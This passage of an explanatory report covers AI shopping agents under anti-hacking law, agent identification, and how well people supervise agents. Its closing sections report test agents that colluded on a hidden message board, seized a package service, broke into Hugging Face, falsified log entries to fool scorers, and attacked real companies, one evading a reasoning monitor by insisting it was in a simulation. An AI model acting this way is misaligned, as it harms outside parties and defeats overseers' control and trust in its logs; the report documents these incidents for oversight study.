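Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Both allow private lawsuits, and the CFAA also carries criminal penalties. Amazon argued that Perplexity's trespass was just as unlawful when it involved "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

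On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. Her reasoning has a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may shut out an outside company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. A company that continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter then breaks the anti-hacking law.

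Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect. Comet could therefore keep shopping throughout the appeal.

### Why the court said the user "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August 2026 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Their reasoning depends on how Comet is built.

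Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out what to do next and send back instructions, such as which link to open. The browser then sends the resulting request to Amazon from the user's computer, using the user's signed-in session. Amazon replies to that computer, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Assistant then takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

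To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was allowed, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Most earlier disputes had been about authorisation, but the panel went no further than whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges read the word as entering the computer system itself, and concluded that the user had done this with the Assistant's help.

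The most quoted line of the opinion is that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That line explains why nobody could sue the Assistant, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because Amazon was suing Perplexity and the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies. The route the messages took helped Perplexity. In *Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas here everything passed through the user's machine. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension had passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Comet did more than that extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise did not directly contact the platform.

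The panel also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary customers might be committing a crime if they used an agent against a site's wishes, because that would count as unauthorised access. The judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The judges also weighed the harms on each side. They thought Amazon's argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product was weak and abstract, and its cybersecurity evidence did not persuade them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

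### What the ruling leaves open

The judges assessed only Amazon's chances of winning under two anti-hacking statutes, on the evidence gathered so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as interference with property). In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

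The result could also differ if the browser ran on the developer's servers, because the developer's machine would then contact Amazon directly and the fact that protected Perplexity would no longer apply. Cooley adds that a company might also "access" a site if it exercised greater control over its agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers to keep the user's device as the point of contact.

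A developer that hosts the browser has the most control over the agent, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning it also runs the greater risk under anti-hacking law. The judges were interpreting a 1986 statute and had no reason to consider who would best supervise agents. But developers who take legal advice when designing their systems now have a reason to give up some control, even though that could weaken oversight.

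Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents entering secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September 2026.

### Amazon turns to contract

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was untrue of its own servers. If evidence showed that those servers had been in direct contact with Amazon's after all, the anti-hacking claim would be open again. As of that filing, no court had decided whether Comet's shopping breaks a contract, or whose contract it would break.

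LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied its public profiles, gives Amazon an encouraging precedent for suing in contract. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the copying was probably not hacking, but later that year, as Ropes & Gray recounts, the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. The case had begun in 2017, however, and such a slow remedy would give little help to a shop trying to stop an agent this week.

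Amazon's Conditions of Use bind its customers, whom it would presumably rather not sue for using a browser. To sue Perplexity instead, Amazon needs to show either that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or that some other duty applies. Perplexity once ran Amazon accounts for Buy with Pro, which may help Amazon show that it accepted the terms. Ropes & Gray suggests two other grounds, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, a tort of interfering with someone's property that American courts have extended to servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated the maker of software for buying tickets quickly, even though ticket brokers operated the software themselves, as Perplexity's users do.

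Amazon has gone back to blocking agents. On 20 September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup message that an unauthorised agent was breaching terms they had accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and copied data from their accounts. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without being able to see them. That addresses the risk of the model repeating a password, but Amazon was presumably also worried about another company storing it. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

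### Is Amazon protecting its customers or its shop?

Amazon makes a security argument and a commercial one, and they deserve different treatment.

Kaba argues in the letter that Comet is a security risk because Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Researchers had also shown that Comet was open to prompt injection. If Amazon can't tell which sessions belong to Comet, it can't watch them more closely or block them when someone finds a new attack. That last point is sound, because a platform has to identify an agent's sessions before it can stop them.

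The argument has a gap, though, because Amazon could screen for some attacks whether or not agents identify themselves. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that an attacker could hide instructions in Amazon's own product photos, which Amazon hosts and could check. The essay also doubts that injection endangers Amazon's customers more than ordinary browser flaws or card fraud do.

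Amazon's commercial argument is that Comet spoils a carefully designed shopping experience, for instance by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. Customers who install Comet presumably accept that loss. Amazon also earns money from sponsored listings, which an agent can ignore, and Perplexity has said people use its agent partly to escape advertising. Amazon's spokesperson said agents should respect a platform's wish not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. But Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature orders from other companies' websites, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking.

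Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. Civil liberties groups supported the company for wider reasons. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the injunction. The Knight Institute and the ACLU urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. Their concern predates AI agents, as the ACLU had already gone to court for researchers who feared prosecution for breaking websites' terms while testing for discrimination, and the EFF had long argued that a breach of terms should not be a federal crime.

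Both sides have a point about disguise. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, which Amazon calls posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork explains that browsers have imitated one another for decades because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. But imitating Chrome so that a page displays properly is different from doing so after the site has asked an agent to identify itself.

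Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, since a distinctive string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The main difficulty with identification rules is that the information that lets a shop stop a malfunctioning agent also lets it exclude a competitor. Economists have modelled this power to exclude, and the proposed AI AGENT Act would restrict it by giving people a right to use agents on platforms.

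### What a site can do without a court

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a public file in which a site lists the programs it doesn't want. The file is only a request, which programs can ignore. Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file in August 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025).

A site can enforce its rules more firmly by blocking agents. It can refuse requests that carry a certain user-agent string, come from a certain data centre, or follow patterns people seldom produce, such as opening forty pages in ten seconds. A determined developer can easily get around each test by changing the string, running the agent on the user's home connection, or slowing it down. Stricter tests catch more agents but also lock out more people, including those who use screen readers and other assistive software.

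Rate limits cap the number of requests an account or program may make. GitHub, for example, has allowed 5,000 API requests an hour to a signed-in user and 60 to an anonymous one. These limits protect the site's servers and slow mass abuse, but they don't help the traveller, because a $600 booking takes no more requests than a $250 one.

### One signed request, step by step

All these measures involve guessing who sent a request. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers at Cloudflare and Google proposed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many internet standards, replaces the guess with a cryptographic signature. OpenAI has used signatures of this kind for its ChatGPT agent since 2025. If the hotel agent used the method, the exchange would go like this:

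1. The developer creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain.
2. The agent software prepares a request to the booking site and adds a line saying where to find that directory.
3. It lists the items that the signature will cover. These include the booking site's domain name and the directory line, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, a key identifier and a label marking the signature as Web Bot Auth.
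4. It computes a signature from those items with the private key, attaches it and sends the request.
5. The booking site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key. It rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a covered item, or the signature has expired, the check fails.
6. The site applies its own policy: admit the agent, slow it down, send it to another interface or turn it away.

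A valid signature proves that someone holding the developer's private key signed those items for that site within that period. Another company can't produce this signature without the key, though it can copy a user-agent string in seconds. The site therefore knows which developer to contact, and it can block that developer's agents without blocking everyone else in the same data centre.

The signature doesn't show who the user is or whether the user wanted this booking. It can be valid even if the agent made the request because of a hidden line in a hotel listing. In its basic form, it doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as the $600, although the underlying standard allows a developer to include more. An agent that identifies itself honestly may still behave badly. A site can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, since people don't sign their requests and neither do agents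 trying to pass for people.

The method suits agents that run on the developer's servers, where the private key is safe. A browser like Comet runs on customers' computers, and a key stored on every one of them would soon leak. The developer could instead sign each request remotely, but its servers would then take part in every visit. That might weaken its legal position, because the Ninth Circuit counted the servers' absence in the developer's favor.

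### Identifiers and permissions

Signatures of this kind usually identify only a developer, so a site that finds one faulty agent must choose between tolerating it and blocking all the developer's customers. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed would let the site block only the faulty agent.

A delegated credential supplies the user's permission, which both leave out. Under OAuth, the agent software sends the traveller to the booking site's own login page, where the traveller approves what the agent is asking to do. The agent software then receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each request for the site to check.

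Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad, such as "view bookings" or "make bookings". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension published in 2023, allows more specific ones, which can include an amount of money. The traveller could approve "one booking, New York, up to $250", and the access token would include that limit. An earlier extension lets a token name both the user and the program acting for them, so the site's log shows the agent as well as the traveller.

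This is the best technical answer to the hotel problem, but it depends almost entirely on the platform. The booking site has to build the interface, offer the spending limit and enforce it. A company that doesn't want agents on its site has little reason to do this, and Amazon offers no such interface for ordinary shopping. A developer that can't get a limited credential will be tempted to use the customer's logged-in session instead.

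### When an agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the traveller has no account at the booking site, so the agent opens one and ticks the box accepting the terms. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

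Disputes will be about what the user authorised. Someone who asks an agent to book a room has probably authorised the steps that booking normally requires, including accepting the site's standard terms. It's less clear that they authorised a paid membership or an unusual penalty clause buried in those terms. Courts also ask whether a site gave reasonable notice of its terms, and consider things like the size and colour of the type. Those tests assume a human reader. An agent can read pale grey text as easily as bold, but the user may never learn what the terms said.

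Amazon doesn't usually need to win this argument, because most of its customers accepted the Conditions of Use themselves when they opened their accounts. The question is harder when an agent accepts the terms of a site that bans agents. If the agent's click binds the user, the user has broken the ban by the very act of agreeing to it. If it doesn't, the site has no contract with that customer. In either case, the site can close the account without going to court, and the user will lose it, not the company that built the agent.

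## Can users supervise agents as the terms expect?

OpenAI and Anthropic make users responsible for overseeing their agents, so it matters which controls users get and how well they use them. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most widely used. A few smaller studies cover agents that browse and shop.

### The controls in current products

An approval prompt makes the agent wait until the user agrees to its next step. ChatGPT's cloud browser should ask before any step that is hard to undo or commits the user to something, such as a payment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to check the website, the item, the date and the price before confirming. This prompt would show the traveller the $600 total in time to refuse it, provided the software recognised the step as a commitment, but it might not show that the room was non-refundable.

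Users can also turn off many approval prompts. Claude's browser extension has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Claude can ask before each action, screen its own actions and ask only when needed, or act without any check. OpenAI's agents for businesses ask by default before they change anything, but whoever builds the agent can change that default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

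Site and tool permissions limit where an agent can go. A business administrator can restrict Claude's browser extension to approved sites or block particular ones, and employees can't override a block. This keeps the agent away from a fraudulent booking site but doesn't protect it from prompt injection on an approved one. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that lets it write only to the folder where it started. This protects the rest of the computer but not that folder.

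A spending limit would suit the hotel booking best, but these browser agents handle that control most crudely. ChatGPT relies on the user to read the price. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, another version of the extension's help page, prohibits all purchases, which prevents the booking as well as the overcharge. A $250 limit on the card would prevent the overcharge and still allow the booking, though it wouldn't catch a $240 room for the wrong night.

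Live view lets the user watch the agent's browser, and takeover lets them operate it themselves. OpenAI had users of its earlier ChatGPT agent take over to type passwords, and captured no screenshots while they did. Live view can reveal a mistake early, but only if the user is watching. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people a browser agent with all these features, and eight wanted to leave it running while they did something else.

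Logs help users work out afterwards what happened, if the logs are accurate. One participant in that study asked the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Most of these products also have a stop button, though it does little about a purchase that takes seconds.

Some controls do less than their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved its own actions, such as creating an email draft, although a user who picks that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder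 from an existing session. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking. These products change quickly, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now lists that agent as discontinued.

### What people do with approval prompts

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get at the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They say developers leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it.

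Anthropic has published the largest body of data on how people supervise agents. By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of that rise may come from people changing a default they never liked. The sample covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

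Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show whether users review prompts carefully, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them concerned harmless commands.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate program that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

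Anthropic used this result to justify making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. I would not rely on the exact percentage, but the testers could have done four times better and still done much worse than the checker.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also worries that people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully. But even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough by itself.

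Users are more critical of plans than of permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably happen because the user prefers another approach, not because they spotted a danger, but they do show that people read the plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user already knows.

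### When people interrupt

Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted a turn, which is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

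That is plausible, but a count of interruptions can't show whether people stopped the right actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve each step, which would leave more time to interrupt each turn.

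In independent data, developers instead did most of their supervising after the agent had stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several companies' coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns but objected to its output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure.

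Reviewing an agent's work after it has finished works well enough for code, because a programmer can discard the code before it takes effect. Only about 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions ended up in the developers' saved work. But a traveller who objects after the agent has finished already has a $600 room booked.

### How well people check an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice errors that nothing flags. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

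Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. Often they reran an example that could never have exposed the defect, or asked the agent to check itself. In five cases they produced the evidence that revealed the defect but didn't recognise it.

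Participants were also usually confident when they failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 misses with a rating. Beginners fixed about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that programming skill matters more than experience with agents.

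Users also have trouble supervising browser agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then designed a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, again with a small sample of twelve people, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. All the participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company, so ordinary shoppers might do worse.

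Supervision helped more against dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. *SusBench* (2025) found that 29 people working alone avoided dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the best agent avoided them 68.3% of the time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent fell for fewer of them in 14 of 16 tasks. They also found the work more demanding, and they concentrated on the agent's path at the expense of the rest of the page. Sometimes they avoided a dark pattern without noticing it.

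### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and asks the user about one in ten. If a careful review takes 15 seconds, the user spends five minutes of each hour on 20 prompts. That is manageable for one agent, but the time grows in proportion to the number of agents, and some people already run several. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes working with three or four sessions at once.

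| Agents running | Prompts per hour | Minutes of review per hour | Time until the 50th prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 37 minutes 30 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 240 | 60 | 12 minutes 30 seconds |

With ten agents, a new prompt arrives every 18 seconds on average, which leaves the user three seconds between reviews. The user then spends most of their time reviewing prompts and saves little time by delegating. They also reach 50 prompts within 15 minutes, and beyond that number Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

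Fifteen seconds is an optimistic estimate for reviewing anything complicated. It is enough to compare a price with a budget, but Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Those times include all the work on the task, so they aren't directly comparable with a single review. Still, if each review took 30 seconds, reviewing six agents' work would take the whole hour. The calculation leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each agent was doing.

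*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and models a point beyond which more review makes oversight worse. But its fatigue curve comes from a simulation, so the decline among Anthropic's testers is better evidence that the effect is real.

Users would have time to review the prompts if agents asked less often. If ten agents asked about one action in a hundred, the user would again have 20 prompts an hour and five minutes of review. But the agent developer's software would then have to pick the right 20 out of 2,000 actions.

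### Supervising by exception

Users may not need to watch every step. An experienced user can let routine work run and focus on the few actions that matter. The engineer with several sessions does this, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers begin overseeing a coding agent before it acts, while they configure it and plan the task. Limits set at that stage still apply when nobody is watching the agent.

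*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight each kind of action needs, and requiring a preview or explicit approval for actions with serious effects. Payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages would each have a rule. A traveller could then ignore an agent's fifty searches and still see its request to pay.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the automatic checker by default, unless the user or administrator had chosen otherwise. The checker looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

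The checker has done well against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack agents, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with the checker on. About 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. But Anthropic's checker let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense for an engineer who knows the system and sees few such requests, but it would do little to protect someone who approves out of habit.

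### Consumers and firms

A firm with security staff can set the limits once for everybody. Its administrators can set the default approval mode, turn off the automatic checker, or add actions that the checker must always refuse. Garner Health, a healthcare company, used these settings to give all 550 employees the same approval mode. A firm can also send a risky change to someone who understands it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

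Firms don't always control their own staff, though. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automatic checker because its engineers were bypassing permission checks to avoid constant prompts. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with those checks switched off.

The traveller has none of this support. They probably chose the settings on the day they installed the agent, and nobody will review them later. A small business may be in much the same position if it has an administrator's control panel but nobody whose job is to use it.

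### Which duties users can carry

Users can reasonably be responsible for the purpose of a task, because only they know it, but they may need help to state it fully. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often changed their goals as they saw results, and those who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day disagreed about which price to use. An agent therefore has to ask when an instruction leaves something important open. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop to ask.

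Users can also set a budget and choose which accounts an agent may enter. They can make these decisions once, without technical knowledge. But the decisions limit the agent only if the product or the card enforces the budget and if withdrawing access actually ends it, which Michael and Roesner found was not always the case. It is also fair to ask the traveller to confirm a single payment when the screen shows $600 next to the $250 limit.

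Users can't reliably review a stream of individual actions, find an instruction hidden in white text, or notice a defect in work they don't understand. They also can't stop a purchase that takes two seconds. A firm can assign some of this oversight to trained staff, but for consumers the agent developer has to do it, because its software handles each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's own experiment, in which the software did far better than the people, supports this division of responsibility.

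## Where has oversight failed, and whose job was it?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also attacked real companies during tests. These are the best-documented oversight failures so far, because both developers published long accounts of them. But they happened in the developers' own tests, often with the usual safeguards off, so they show what a platform may have to face but little about how a provider, a developer and a customer divide oversight in an ordinary deployment. The evidence on ordinary deployments is thinner and often rests on one person's account. It comes from cases where coding agents deleted their users' data and one where an agent attacked a stranger's reputation.

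For each case, it helps to ask who could have seen the problem, who could have limited or stopped the agent, who actually did, how long it took, and who bore the loss.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared service that supplied their software packages.

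METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated what the agents did next. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the benchmark scored their answers. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

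OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come mostly from its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | A month later, agents were still passing messages this way |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
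| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and restricted access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI, which was a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
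| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI stopped the tests |

The most damaging mistake seems to have been made on 27 June, when the responders let a hacking test continue even though they knew its agents were misusing a shared system. The activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network, so they may have thought that only OpenAI was at risk. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

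OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so it was the model provider, agent developer, deployer and user. A split in responsibility between companies therefore can't explain this failure. OpenAI had the logs and could limit or stop the agents, but it seems to have lacked a rule requiring someone to stop a test once agents left their assigned environment. More monitoring would not have fixed that, because the monitoring had already worked.

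Isolation was the main limit on the agents, and it failed because they could all reach the package service. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents normally run with, to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, it reran the benchmark with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding agent. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level, and Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for customers, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product. Its agreement with METR excluded both the safeguards and the company's response, so METR's independent review can't confirm either.

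Stopping the agents also took longer than the term "off switch" suggests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

### What the platform could do

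Hugging Face could see only what reached its own servers. Its security software, which uses AI to sort alarming signals from routine ones, flagged the intrusion. The company responded well, closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its credentials. But the attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a new arrangement that alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which is presumably faster than the old one.

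Hugging Face could not work out whose agents had attacked it, or even which model they used. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and they first submitted them to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead did the work with an open-weight model on its own computers. The filters were meant to prevent misuse, but they slowed down the investigation, and the agents that caused the damage were running without them.

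Hugging Face bore the costs of the intrusion, hired outside forensic specialists and reported it to the police. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company for storage and took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test.

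The incident also casts doubt on logs as a form of oversight, because a log is good evidence only if the agent can't reach the system that writes it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, and in at least 96 of them an agent had falsified entries to show a different command from the one it ran. The examples METR found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents inside OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

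### Anthropic found its incidents months later

Nine days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

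Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Only one of the attacks described in detail ended because the mistake was noticed. The model itself noticed it and stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This was mostly luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the same situation.

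Anthropic held the transcripts the whole time, but nobody had read them with this question in mind. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident, which came to light about seven months later, in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

Some automatic monitors would have helped. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch this kind of behaviour reliably. A second type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

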